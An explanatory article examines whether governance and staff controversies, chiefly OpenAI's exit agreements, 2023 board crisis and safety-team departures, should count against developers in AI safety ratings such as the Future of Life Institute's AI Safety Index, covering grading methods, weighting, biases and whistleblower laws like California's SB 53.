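# Whether governance and employment controversies count as safety lapses in AI company ratings

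## What AI safety ratings measure and which episodes are disputed

An AI safety rating is a published grade or score that compares how AI developers manage the risks of their systems. Nonprofits, university groups and independent researchers have issued such ratings since about 2023. The raters broadly agree that a developer should earn credit for testing a model for dangerous abilities before release, but they disagree about whether disputes over how a company is run or how it treats its staff count as safety lapses.

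The best-known disputed episodes took place at OpenAI. In 2023 its board fired the chief executive, who returned within days. In 2024 the public learned that departing employees had faced financial pressure not to criticise the company, and several of its safety researchers left. Some readers of ratings see these events as clear evidence about safety, while others see them as ordinary corporate trouble that is little guide to what a model might do.

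A safety lapse is an act or omission by a developer that raises the risk from its models or breaks a safety duty or promise. A governance or employment controversy is a dispute about how a company is directed or how it treats staff, and does not in itself involve a model failure. One event can be both, and people disagree about when a controversy also counts as a lapse.

### Who rates developers, and for whom

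The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is one of the most comprehensive current ratings. It is published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies. The summer 2026 edition covers nine companies from the United States, China and Europe on 37 indicators, each a single item of evidence or practice, such as the quality of a whistleblowing policy. The institute groups the indicators into six domains, including Governance and Accountability, and seven outside experts graded the companies by domain. Anthropic came first with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

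SaferAI, a research nonprofit, grades only the safety frameworks in which developers set out how they will identify, assess and reduce catastrophic risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of these documents against 65 weighted criteria, many of them drawn from practice in aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%. Other raters test models instead of assessing companies. The security startup Gray Swan runs a tracker of 17 benchmarks for AI agents, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. A staff dispute cannot count towards a score of that kind.

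Raters rank companies differently because they measure different things. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by Zach Stein-Perlman, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues credited explicit written commitments, and they attribute the gap to other raters also crediting published safety research and model cards, in which developers report a model's test results. The ratings are also not fully independent. The Future of Life Institute takes its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and draws on AI Lab Watch's record of safety research, so two ratings may agree because they rely on the same evidence.

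Stelling and colleagues list the intended readers as regulators looking for gaps in the law, investors judging their exposure, firms that build products on someone else's model, and campaigners. Companies that buy AI services also read the grades, and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores do not certify how safely any one model performs in use. AI developers are readers too. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Kulp (*It's 'kind of jarring'*, 2025) that the industry had begun to take the Index more seriously in the absence of government standards.

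Grades also reflect which dangers the graders think matter. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share that concern. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the method penalises developers who release model weights openly and leave safety controls to the businesses that use the models.

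### Why raters work from public evidence

These raters rely on what companies publish, what journalists uncover and what former employees disclose. None of them can compel a developer to hand over internal records. The Future of Life Institute also uses a voluntary survey of 35 questions, with sections on whistleblowing, outside testing and the internal use of new models. Five of the nine companies answered it in 2026, while Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

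This dependence affects which indicators the Index uses. The Future of Life Institute would like to know how much each company spends on protecting its model weights from theft, but companies rarely disclose that, so the Index looks at how they assess their models' cybersecurity risks instead. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify company claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful, and that focusing on documented practice may undervalue hard-to-measure things like safety culture. Much of the argument over the OpenAI episodes is about whether they give outsiders a rare view of that culture.

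Written promises may also overstate or understate what a developer does. Stelling and colleagues cite xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. They write that without an independent audit, outsiders cannot tell whether a company with thin paperwork is more careful than one with good paperwork.

Governments have begun to add to the evidence available to raters. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and sets fines of up to $1 million for a violation. In September 2026 six American companies signed a voluntary White House accord that calls for outside assessment of their safety practices. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, the assessors report to a committee of each company's board. Raters would still have to wait for a company to publish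 the findings.

### Outcomes, processes and organisation

The evidence that reaches a rater falls into three kinds, which differ in how close they stand to the harm.

Outcome evidence records what a model did. In the 2026 Index, reviewers criticised xAI over reports that people had used Grok to produce nude images of others, including minors, and gave the company an F for current harms. Such evidence needs little interpretation once the facts are established, but many entries of this type are still allegations in unfinished lawsuits. It also becomes available only after harm has occurred. Stelling and colleagues note that aviation and nuclear power learned from accidents over decades, and that some harms from advanced AI could be irreversible or global, making it impossible to learn that way.

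Process evidence records what a developer did to a model before it could harm anyone. The standard example is testing by outside experts before release. OpenAI disclosed that some of its external testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". A rater can usually establish that a test happened, but it is harder to judge whether the test was any good. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria check whether a commitment exists and cannot detect a badly designed one.

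Organisational evidence covers who can stop a release and the company's reporting culture, meaning how far employees can raise safety concerns without fear and expect the company to act on them. The Index's reviewers, for instance, marked OpenAI down because its leadership can override its internal Safety Advisory Group. Organisational evidence can be available years before any accident, but it is the evidence least directly connected to the model, and a reader must make several inferences to link a chain of command to a harm.

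All three OpenAI episodes belong to this last kind.

### The three OpenAI episodes

In May 2024, journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, which barred them from criticising the company, even truthfully. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, the shares or similar units they had already earned. After the reports, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested equity, and it released most former employees from the agreements.

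On 17 November 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of the company's employees threatened to leave. Altman returned as chief executive within five days, under a changed board.

In May 2024, the two leaders of OpenAI's superalignment team resigned and the company dissolved the team, which had worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Other safety researchers left that year, and some publicly criticized the company's priorities.

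The exit agreements governed what former employees could say, the board crisis decided who ran OpenAI, and the departures changed who worked there. No model malfunctioned in any of these events, so a rater who looked only at OpenAI's models could have tested them the day before and the day after each event and found no difference.

Each event could still affect the risk from a model indirectly. A former employee who knows of a hazard may keep quiet to protect her equity, so regulators may learn of it late or never. Directors who have seen a dismissal reversed may hesitate to block a release. A company with fewer safety researchers may test less. People who agree on every detail of the episodes can still disagree about the factual question of whether any of these effects occurred at OpenAI.

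### Entry, heading and weight

"Should these episodes count?" runs together three questions that can have different answers.

Raters first have to decide whether governance and employment controversies belong in a safety score at all. They can count all of them, none of them, or only those that pass a connection test, meaning that the episode bears on safety information, safety authority or safety staffing. An agreement that silences safety researchers would pass this test, but a dispute over sales commissions would not. Some raters settle the question through their choice of sources. Stelling and colleagues, for example, score only the published frameworks, so news events cannot change their percentages.

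A rater who includes an episode has to choose a category for it. The exit agreements could go under governance, because they concern the treatment of staff, or under information sharing, because they restricted what the public could learn. The loss of a research team could count against governance or against technical safety research. A rater who files one event under two categories counts it twice. Raters could also score governance and employment matters separately from the safety grade, so readers can decide whether to consider them.

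The remaining question is how much weight to give an episode, and a low weight can cancel the effect of the other two answers. If a rating averages six domains equally, as the Future of Life Institute's overall grade does, an episode that lowers a company's grade by a full letter in one domain lowers its average by only a sixth of a letter. That is often too little to change the published overall grade, so counting the episode gives nearly the same result as excluding it. A rater must also decide how long an event from 2023 should keep affecting a company's score.

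### Predictive validity, visibility bias and the halo effect

Predictive validity is how well a measure forecasts the outcome it is used to predict. A driving test has it if people who pass go on to have fewer accidents than people who fail would have had. To check a safety rating, researchers could record companies' scores in one year, count serious safety failures in the following years, and compute the correlation between the two, a number from −1 to 1 in which 0 means no linear relationship. If high scores mean good practice, the correlation for a valid rating should be clearly negative. With only nine companies, it would have to be stronger than about 0.67 in either direction to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A company may also respond to a bad score by improving its practices, which could prevent the failures the score predicted and make the rating look inaccurate.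 Stelling and colleagues explicitly assume that better frameworks are linked to lower risk.

Visibility bias arises because some companies' troubles reach the press far more often than others'. Suppose two developers each have ten serious staff disputes, and reporters learn of eight at the first, which is famous and whose employees talk to journalists, but only two at the second. A rater who counts press reports will wrongly find the first company four times as troubled. A lack of reports is also hard to interpret, since it may mean that staff are content, that they are afraid to speak, or that no reporters cover the company. The 2026 Index found no public record of retaliation, leaks or disputes over confidentiality agreements at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. Some reviewers concluded that there was little to evaluate, while others noted the absence of reported incidents.

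The halo effect is the tendency to let a general impression influence judgements on unrelated points. The psychologist Edward Thorndike named it in 1920, after he found that army officers who rated a man highly on one quality tended to rate him highly on the rest. Bad impressions can also have this effect, so a reviewer who has just read about the exit agreements might mark down OpenAI's biological-risk testing without any justification in the test results. The effect is easy to confuse with a reasonable inference. If a company has hidden one thing, a reader may have grounds to trust its other statements less, and a lower mark for an unverified claim about testing could be fair. Lowering the mark for a test that outsiders had run and published would be an example of the halo effect.

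## How current ratings count these episodes

Among current ratings, the AI Safety Index most explicitly covers events like OpenAI's exit agreements. The Summer 2026 edition was the latest listed on the Future of Life Institute's home page in October 2026. Its evidence on OpenAI mentions the exit agreements and the departures of safety staff in only one sentence. Readers can't tell from the published grades exactly how much that sentence lowered OpenAI's grade, but they can work out rough limits.

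### The indicator for reporting culture

The Governance and Accountability domain has four indicators. One covers a company's legal structure and mandate. The other three cover whistleblowing: how much of its policy a company publishes, how good that policy is, and how the company has treated people who raised concerns. The institute calls the last one "Reporting Culture & Whistleblowing Track Record". It included this indicator because even an impressive written policy fails if employees fear retaliation or doubt that anyone will act.

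The Future of Life Institute draws on six kinds of evidence for this indicator:

- documented whistleblowing cases, with the concern raised and the company's response
- the use, scope and enforcement of non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements
- signals from leaders that encourage or discourage dissent
- outside evidence of psychological safety, meaning that staff feel able to speak up without punishment
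- patterns of safety information leaking from the company
- departures linked to safety governance

OpenAI's exit agreements clearly belong under this indicator. So do the departures of its safety researchers, if they had to do with safety governance. A researcher who resigned over neglected testing would count, unlike one who left for a higher salary. The 2023 board crisis fits less well because the indicator is about employees, and the crisis was a fight between directors and a chief executive. A reviewer could still treat it as a signal from leadership about dissent.

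The institute also gives reviewers notes on best practice. An exemplary company would have a clear recent pattern of protecting staff who report safety problems and acting on their reports. It would have publicly promised not to enforce old non-disclosure agreements on safety topics, and its leaders would have praised internal critics. Few leaks would reach the press, because the company would deal with problems internally. It would have had no credible case of retaliation in the past 24 months, and would have run at least one anonymous survey in which 70% or more of staff agreed that they could raise safety concerns without fear.

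None of the nine companies' 2026 entries includes such a survey. Under this heading, reviewers mostly see reported disputes, with a few positive items such as Anthropic's endorsement of California's SB 53, which also protects some AI whistleblowers.

### The 24-month rule

Under the notes on best practice, reviewers should also weigh evidence from the last 24 months twice as heavily as older evidence, to reward reform. This is guidance rather than a formula, because reviewers never enter a number for each piece of evidence. An episode loses half its weight after two years and keeps the rest indefinitely, because the Future of Life Institute sets no date after which episodes stop counting.

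The institute stopped collecting evidence for the 2026 edition on 3 June 2026, so the window opened in early June 2024. The board crisis of November 2023 happened well before then. The exit agreements became public and the two superalignment leaders resigned in May 2024, a few weeks too early to fall within the window. The "Right to Warn" letter, in which current and former employees of AI companies asked for stronger whistleblower protection, is dated 4 June 2024, just inside the window. The letter was largely a response to the exit agreements, but a reviewer who applied the rule strictly would give it twice as much weight as the agreements themselves.

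Few reviewers are likely to be that literal, but the example shows that a sharp cut-off works badly for a connected series of events. It also shows that the three OpenAI episodes now count mostly as old evidence. A better rule might be to check whether the company has since changed the practice, because the institute says it wants to reward such changes.

### What reviewers read about each company

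The OpenAI entry for 2026 opens with the January 2026 firing of Ryan Beiermeister, an executive who had opposed a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT. OpenAI cited sexual discrimination as the reason. A recap from earlier editions follows, with one sentence covering safety-driven resignations, the disputes over non-disparagement and equity clawback clauses, and the "Right to Warn" movement. According to the recap, no whistleblowing or retaliation cases at OpenAI became public between the Summer and Winter 2025 editions.

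The board crisis does not appear in the 2026 Governance evidence. The entry on OpenAI's structure describes its conversion into a public benefit corporation, the nonprofit foundation that still controls it, and the committee that oversees safety and security. A reviewer who wanted to know whether that board could withstand a revolt by staff and investors would have to rely on their own memory of the crisis. Reviewers are experts in the field and surely remember it, but readers cannot tell whether it affected the grades they gave.

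The crisis was much more prominent in the first edition, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), where reviewers read about it under an indicator for leadership. The entry quoted the board's complaint about Altman's candour, an independent investigation's later finding that his conduct "did not mandate removal", and a former director's accusation that he had withheld information from the board. The institute dropped the leadership indicator when it redesigned the domain for 2025.

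Reviewers' comments have shifted too. In 2024 they praised OpenAI's original nonprofit structure but worried about the disbanding of safety teams and the move towards a for-profit model. In Summer 2025 the Future of Life Institute advised the company to rebuild its lost safety team capacity. A year later the institute's main recommendations to OpenAI were about who can override the Safety Advisory Group, how measurable the thresholds in OpenAI's framework are, when the company tests models for internal use, and its lobbying. The published summary of reviewers' comments on Governance in 2026 cites the Beiermeister case against OpenAI but doesn't mention the exit agreements or the board crisis.

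Reviewers still count non-disparagement agreements, but they now criticize Meta most harshly for them. Meta obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that bars Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, from promoting her memoir or disparaging the company, with fines of $50,000 for each breach. Reviewers wrote that this enforcement lowered Meta's grade, although the memoir is about Facebook, not an AI model. Anthropic's entry credits the company with publicly renouncing non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements in July 2024.

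Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral all received an F for Governance in 2026 even though they had no reported disputes. They had published no whistleblowing policy. Meta received a D+ and OpenAI a C, so a poor record did not cause a fail at a company with published policies and a developed governance structure.

### How one episode can lower and raise a score

The exit agreements also bear on the two indicators for whistleblowing policy, where their effect partly runs in OpenAI's favour.

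The Future of Life Institute itself scores each company's whistleblowing policy from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria, based on international standards and some additions specific to AI. One criterion is whether the policy states that non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements cannot prevent someone from reporting a safety problem. Anthropic and Google scored 9 on this, OpenAI 7, and the other six companies 0. Across all 29 criteria, Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7. No other company averaged above 1.0.

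In Summer 2025, OpenAI was the only company in the Index that had published its full whistleblowing policy, and the Future of Life Institute noted that it did so only after the press had exposed its restrictive non-disparagement clauses. The institute then urged Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta to match OpenAI's transparency. The episode counts against OpenAI's track record, but it also led to the document that earns the company credit for transparency. Counting the episode both ways is reasonable if the Index is meant to describe a company's present practice, but would be odd if it were meant to judge a company's character.

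The policy is weak in areas close to the original problem. OpenAI scored 2 out of 10 for protecting staff who report deception of outside evaluators, regulators or the public, and 0 for protecting reports to external AI safety bodies. Anthropic and Google scored 10 on both. But OpenAI scored 10 for both confirming receipt of a report within seven days and giving feedback within three months, while Anthropic scored 0 on each. A rater who looked only at the 2024 episode would miss these strengths and weaknesses.

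### From evidence to a letter grade

Each of the seven reviewers graded only the domains that suited their expertise. Those who graded Governance read the evidence on all four of its indicators and gave each company a single letter grade for the domain. The Future of Life Institute set no weights for the indicators but supplied a short grading scale. A B means defined accountability with minor gaps in enforcement or transparency, a C means basic mechanisms that a company applies inconsistently or explains poorly, and a D means vague roles and limited channels for reporting.

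Because reviewers choose their own weights, two who agree on every fact and indicator can still give a company grades more than a full letter apart. Suppose both think OpenAI deserves a B (3.0) on structure and policy and an F (0) on its track record. A reviewer who gives the track record a tenth of the weight would give the company 2.7, or B-, while one who gives it half the weight would give 1.5, or D+. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see whether differences like this occurred.

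The institute converts the letter grades to numbers on the American grade-point scale, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, and averages the reviewers' grades in each domain. Because the six domains count equally towards the overall score, Governance indicators weigh more than those in domains with more indicators. If reviewers weighed the indicators within each domain equally, reporting culture, one of four in Governance, would make up one twenty-fourth of the overall score, or about 4%. Each of the ten indicators in Information Sharing would make up one sixtieth, or under 2%.

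On that assumption, raising OpenAI's reporting culture grade from an F to an A would add 4.0 ÷ 24, or about 0.17, to its overall score. Anthropic would still be ahead, since OpenAI scored 2.28 in 2026 and Anthropic 2.66. But OpenAI's overall letter grade could change, because a C+ begins at 2.3, and an improvement of about half a letter in reporting culture would be enough to reach it. The institute's report gives OpenAI both letters for the same 2.28, a C in the results table and a C+ in the text beside it.

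### Governance grades over four editions

| Edition | Indicators in the domain | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 10 | C+ | D+ |
| Summer 2025 | 5 | A- | C- |
| Winter 2025 | 4 | B- | C+ |
| Summer 2026 | 4 | B | C |

OpenAI's grade rose over the year after the first edition and then fell one step. The domain kept changing over the same period, so these movements are not good evidence that a penalty for the 2023 and 2024 controversies faded until the Beiermeister case revived the issue.

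In the first edition of the Future of Life Institute's ratings, one of the Governance domain's ten indicators covered both whistleblower protection and non-disparagement agreements. The other nine included the board, commercial partnerships, the mission statement, military work and the terms of service. In Summer 2025 the institute cut the domain to five indicators, three of them on whistleblowing, and moved lobbying on safety regulation into it from the transparency domain. By Winter 2025 it had cut Governance to four indicators and moved lobbying to Information Sharing.

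The move coincides with the largest grade changes in the table after 2024. When lobbying stopped counting towards this grade, Anthropic fell from A- to B- and OpenAI rose from C- to C+. Reviewers criticised OpenAI's lobbying in both 2024 and 2026, and in 2026 they also credited Anthropic with generally positive engagement on policy. Counting lobbying may have widened the gap between the two companies in Summer 2025. But reviewers may also have rewarded OpenAI for completing its restructuring in October 2025 with the nonprofit still in control, and the letter grades alone are not enough to separate these causes.

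The grading standards and the review panel also changed, so identical evidence could have received a different grade in another edition. In 2024 a C required "considerable efforts toward responsible governance", whereas in 2026 it required only basic accountability mechanisms. Four reviewers, Stuart Russell, David Krueger, Sneha Revanur and Tegan Maharaj, served on the 2024, Summer 2025 and Summer 2026 panels, but other members changed.

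xAI's grades show how much the domain depends on what has become public. The company received a C- in Summer 2025, the same letter as OpenAI. It had been registered as a benefit corporation, a legal form that commits a company to a social purpose, but had quietly given up that status in May 2024. The institute still recorded it as a benefit corporation in December 2024, and the change became public only in August 2025. xAI's Governance grade then fell to a D in Winter 2025 and an F in Summer 2026. Other things changed at xAI in that period, including its sale to SpaceX, so the lost status need not explain the whole fall. Reviewers in the first two editions nevertheless graded a company whose legal commitments they could not have known correctly.

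### The overall scores without Governance

One way to test how much these matters affect the final ranking is to remove the Governance domain and average the other five. If S is a company's overall score and G is its Governance score, the new score is (6S − G) ÷ 5.

In Summer 2025, Anthropic scored 2.64 overall, with an A- (3.7) for Governance. Without Governance, its score would be (2.64 × 6 − 3.7) ÷ 5, or about 2.43. OpenAI scored 2.10 overall, with a C- (1.7) for Governance, and its score would be (2.10 × 6 − 1.7) ÷ 5, or 2.18. Excluding Governance shrinks Anthropic's lead from 0.54 to about 0.25.

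These figures are approximate because the institute rounds scores down to the nearest letter grade. In 2024, it gave a C+ for a score of 2.67, although a B- is worth 2.7. An A- can therefore mean any score from 3.7 to just under 4.0. Allowing for this, Anthropic's score without Governance is between 2.37 and 2.43, and OpenAI's is between 2.12 and 2.18. Removing Governance cuts Anthropic's lead roughly in half, but Anthropic stays ahead anywhere in these ranges.

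The order is less certain lower in the table. xAI scored 1.23 overall with a C- for Governance, and Meta scored 1.06 with a D-. Without Governance, both score about 1.1, and xAI's lead of 0.17 nearly disappears. The remaining difference is smaller than the rounding error, so either company could be ahead.

The same calculation gives more mixed results for the other editions. The Future of Life Institute published exact domain scores for 2024, so that row doesn't need a range.

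| Edition | Anthropic's lead over OpenAI, all domains | Lead without Governance |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Summer 2025 | 0.54 | 0.19 to 0.31 |
| Winter 2025 | 0.36 | 0.29 to 0.43 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.38 | 0.20 to 0.32 |

The first row is the most surprising because removing Governance makes almost no difference to Anthropic's lead, even though the 2024 edition appeared about a year after the board crisis and seven months after the exit agreements became public. OpenAI scored 1.43 for Governance that year and 1.32 overall, so the domain slightly raised its average. Reviewers gave OpenAI's governance a low score, but they gave even lower scores to its safety framework, its plans for controlling advanced AI and its transparency.

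The Summer 2025 result also calls for careful interpretation, because most of the change comes from Anthropic's score. Removing Governance lowers that score by at least 0.21 and raises OpenAI's by at most about 0.08. The two companies differ in this domain mainly because Anthropic's grade is very good, and reviewers credited its structure as a public benefit corporation. The removal would raise Google DeepMind's score more than OpenAI's, though none of the three episodes happened at Google DeepMind.

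Removing a domain from the score is also different from assuming a clean record in it. If OpenAI had earned Anthropic's A- in the domain in Summer 2025, its overall score would have risen by about a third of a point, to 2.43, and it would still have come second.

All these calculations overstate the effect of the episodes because the domain also covered legal structure, the quality of written policies and, in Summer 2025, lobbying. If every reviewer had weighed the five Summer 2025 indicators equally, moving OpenAI's reporting culture from an F to an A would have added about 0.13. But the calculations could understate the effect if the episodes also lowered OpenAI's grades in other domains, through a halo effect or a justified loss of trust.

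### Ratings that use other evidence

SaferAI rates risk governance but does not count these episodes, because it scores only the published text of a company's safety framework. It divides the framework into risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. According to the Future of Life Institute, the governance part covers who owns each risk, independent oversight, disclosure and a safety-oriented culture. A company whose framework made a strong commitment to internal dissent could score well even while its lawyers enforced gag clauses. The institute's reviewers grade companies on the same indicators but can consider what a company has done as well as what it has promised.

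The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, measures disclosure. Its 2023 and 2024 editions used 100 yes-or-no indicators covering how a developer builds a model, what the model can do and how people use it. Some indicators concern labour, but they cover the workers who produce training data, not the developer's departing staff. OpenAI's exit agreements are arguably a transparency matter because they limited what the public could learn about the company, but they fall outside the index, which covers only what a company publishes about its models.

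*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies on promises made to the Biden administration from 2023 onwards, including testing by outside experts, protection of model weights and labelling of AI-generated content. None of the promises dealt with employment contracts or the powers of a board. OpenAI came first with 83%, although all three episodes had already happened. This doesn't contradict the D+ it received for Governance in 2024, because the two ratings share almost no evidence.

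AI Lab Watch covered this kind of conduct in two places. Stein-Perlman's original 2024 scorecard had a category for internal governance, which included matters such as company structure and provision for whistleblowers. In July 2024 he added a separate page listing what he called integrity incidents at the leading developers. Readers could compare that list with the scores and decide how much weight to give each incident.

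## The case for counting them

Supporters of counting these episodes argue that a company's treatment of its staff and directors affects whether anyone will notice a dangerous model in time and be able to stop it. The Future of Life Institute, which rates AI companies, makes this argument. The "Right to Warn" letter, written by employees, made a version of it in 2024, and two watchdog groups made another in a 2025 dossier on OpenAI.

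### Who makes the argument

The Future of Life Institute gives a reason for each of its governance indicators. On whistleblowing, it argues that commercial pressure and technical complexity create risks that only insiders can identify, and it calls strong policies "a critical last mile of defense when internal safeguards fail". It warns that without them, companies can quietly drop safety commitments while the people best placed to prevent harm stay silent. It wants to identify companies where raising a concern "feels like following protocol rather than betraying the company or colleagues".

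The Future of Life Institute also prefers evidence of what companies do to evidence of what they promise, and made this one of its criteria for choosing indicators in Summer 2025. A year later it concluded that reassuring statements by the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI diverged from their companies' commercial conduct, which made stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". On this view, the exit agreements are better evidence of OpenAI's openness than a policy on its website, because OpenAI asked people to sign them.

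*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) came from people closer to the problem. Of its 13 signatories, 11 were current or former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind. Seven signed by name, including Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, formerly of OpenAI, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. All four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. Russell also grades companies for the AI Safety Index, so the letter and the Index are not entirely independent support for this view.

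The signatories argue that AI companies know much more than the public about what their systems can do, how well their safeguards work and how likely various harms are. Companies have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and in 2024 they had only weak duties to share this information with governments. Until governments can oversee these companies effectively, hardly anyone except current and former employees can hold them to account. But broad confidentiality agreements bar employees from raising concerns with anyone except the company, which may be ignoring the problem. The signatories write that ordinary whistleblower law is not enough, because it focuses on illegal activity and many of the risks that worry them are not yet illegal.

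They ask companies to commit to four principles:

- not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested economic benefits
- to provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation
- to support open criticism, including in public, as long as staff protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed

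The principle on confidential information is the most demanding for companies, but the signatories accept that once a company has an adequate anonymous channel, staff should use it first.

When the letter appeared, OpenAI already had an anonymous hotline and had just formed a Safety and Security Committee that included Altman, as The Decoder reported. A company hotline meets only part of the request for a channel that also reaches regulators and an independent body. Two years later, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic 10 out of 10 for letting investigators and people who report anonymously communicate with each other. Mistral scored 2 and every other company, including OpenAI, scored 0. For protecting staff who go to the media after other routes have failed, Google scored 10, OpenAI 5 and the other seven companies 0.

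Two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, criticised OpenAI's leaders as well as its rules in *The OpenAI Files*, published in June 2025. It draws on more than 200 sources, including accounts from dozens of former employees. The accompanying press release from the Tech Oversight Project, *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025), lists restrictive agreements and threats to vested equity alongside broken safety commitments and a habit of putting product launches ahead of responsible development. Sacha Haworth, the Tech Oversight Project's executive director, accused Altman of lying to board members and refusing to invest in product safety.

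Nolan (2025) notes in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* that OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment and that much of the dossier's material had already appeared in the press. The dossier is therefore more useful as an argument about what the episodes mean together than as new evidence that they happened. A rater who counted both the dossier and the original news stories would count the same events twice.

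The OpenAI Files states that the integrity of OpenAI's leaders "must reflect the magnitude and severity of the mission". This is partly a claim about what the company owes the public. A rater who agrees could still ask how a failure of integrity makes a model more dangerous, and supporters can point to four mechanisms.

### Staff who cannot warn

Suppose an engineer finds that a new model will help users grow a dangerous pathogen despite the company's safeguards. She tells her manager, who decides that a fix would delay the release too long. She could then tell a regulator, a journalist or outside researchers. But if she expects to lose her shares for doing so, she may say nothing, and the company would then release the model unfixed.

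An employee who leaves the company can normally speak more freely, because she no longer has a job there to lose. An agreement that puts her vested equity at risk if she speaks gives the company a new way to keep her quiet.

A standard contract also affects everyone who knows about the hazard, so it can do more damage than a threat to one person. In a hypothetical case, five former employees know of a hazard, and each has an independent 30% chance of warning the authorities. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. If a contract lowers each person's chance to 5%, the chance of any warning falls to 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

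Managers may also take more risks when they expect staff to stay silent. A non-disparagement agreement could therefore make a company less careful even if nobody has found a hazard to report. Outsiders would struggle to detect either effect because they cannot count warnings that staff never gave.

### Laws that protect warnings

California and Illinois both protect such warnings in their AI safety laws, which supports treating silencing staff as a safety problem as well as an employment dispute.

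California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report violations of the law. According to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI, it does not protect someone who reports a serious public danger that breaks no law, although New York's does. The Right to Warn letter's claim about whistleblower law was therefore correct for California, OpenAI's home state, but too broad for the whole country.

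SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, closed part of this gap. According to the text published by Counsel Stack, a legal database, a developer may not make or enforce a policy or contract that stops covered employees from reporting when they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's safety rules. Covered employees are those whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

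The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. Large developers must give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting such dangers, and must give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

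SB 53 protects much less than the letter asked for. It covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company with the power to act, but not to the press or the public, so a former OpenAI employee who wanted to criticise the company in a newspaper would gain little from it. LawAI notes that a risk of 49 deaths would fall below the law's threshold, and that the state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating against a whistleblower, compared with up to $1 million for other violations. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, legislators removed contractors from the protections, although AI companies often hire contractors to test their models.

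Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when its governor signed a similar law that both OpenAI and Anthropic approved of, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same definition of a covered employee and the same thresholds for catastrophic risk as California's law. The Future of Life Institute lists the Illinois law's ban on retaliation and anonymous channel alongside California's. The law takes effect in January 2027 and also changes the state's general Whistleblower Act to protect people who report violations in good faith, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

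The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can voluntarily sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, has a broader measure on "healthy risk culture". The institute's summary gives the example of a company that reminds workers of its whistleblower policy every year and makes the policy easy to find, for instance by publishing it. Under the Code, informing staff of their protections is part of managing risk.

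These provisions are good evidence that warnings from staff are a safety matter. They are weaker evidence that silence has already caused harm, because legislators can act on a plausible danger without measuring it. They also do not support counting every grievance at an AI company, because the new protections in California and Illinois cover reports about catastrophic risks and broken safety rules, so a dispute over pay would not qualify.

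### Directors who cannot stop a release

A board can stop a dangerous release only if it learns of the danger, has the legal power to act, is willing to use that power and can make its decision last. If directors receive an incomplete account of a safety test, they may approve a release they would otherwise have refused. Even fully informed directors may fail to stop it if staff and investors can force them to back down.

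The 2023 crisis raised both concerns at OpenAI, since the board complained that Altman had not been candid with it, and its decision to remove him was reversed within days. The Future of Life Institute argues that a company's legal structure matters most when safety conflicts with profit, because ordinary company law may push managers to put shareholders first. Outsiders can read about a structure at any time, but they rarely see a board try to use its powers against a chief executive, so supporters of counting the crisis can reasonably treat it as a test of whether those powers work in practice.

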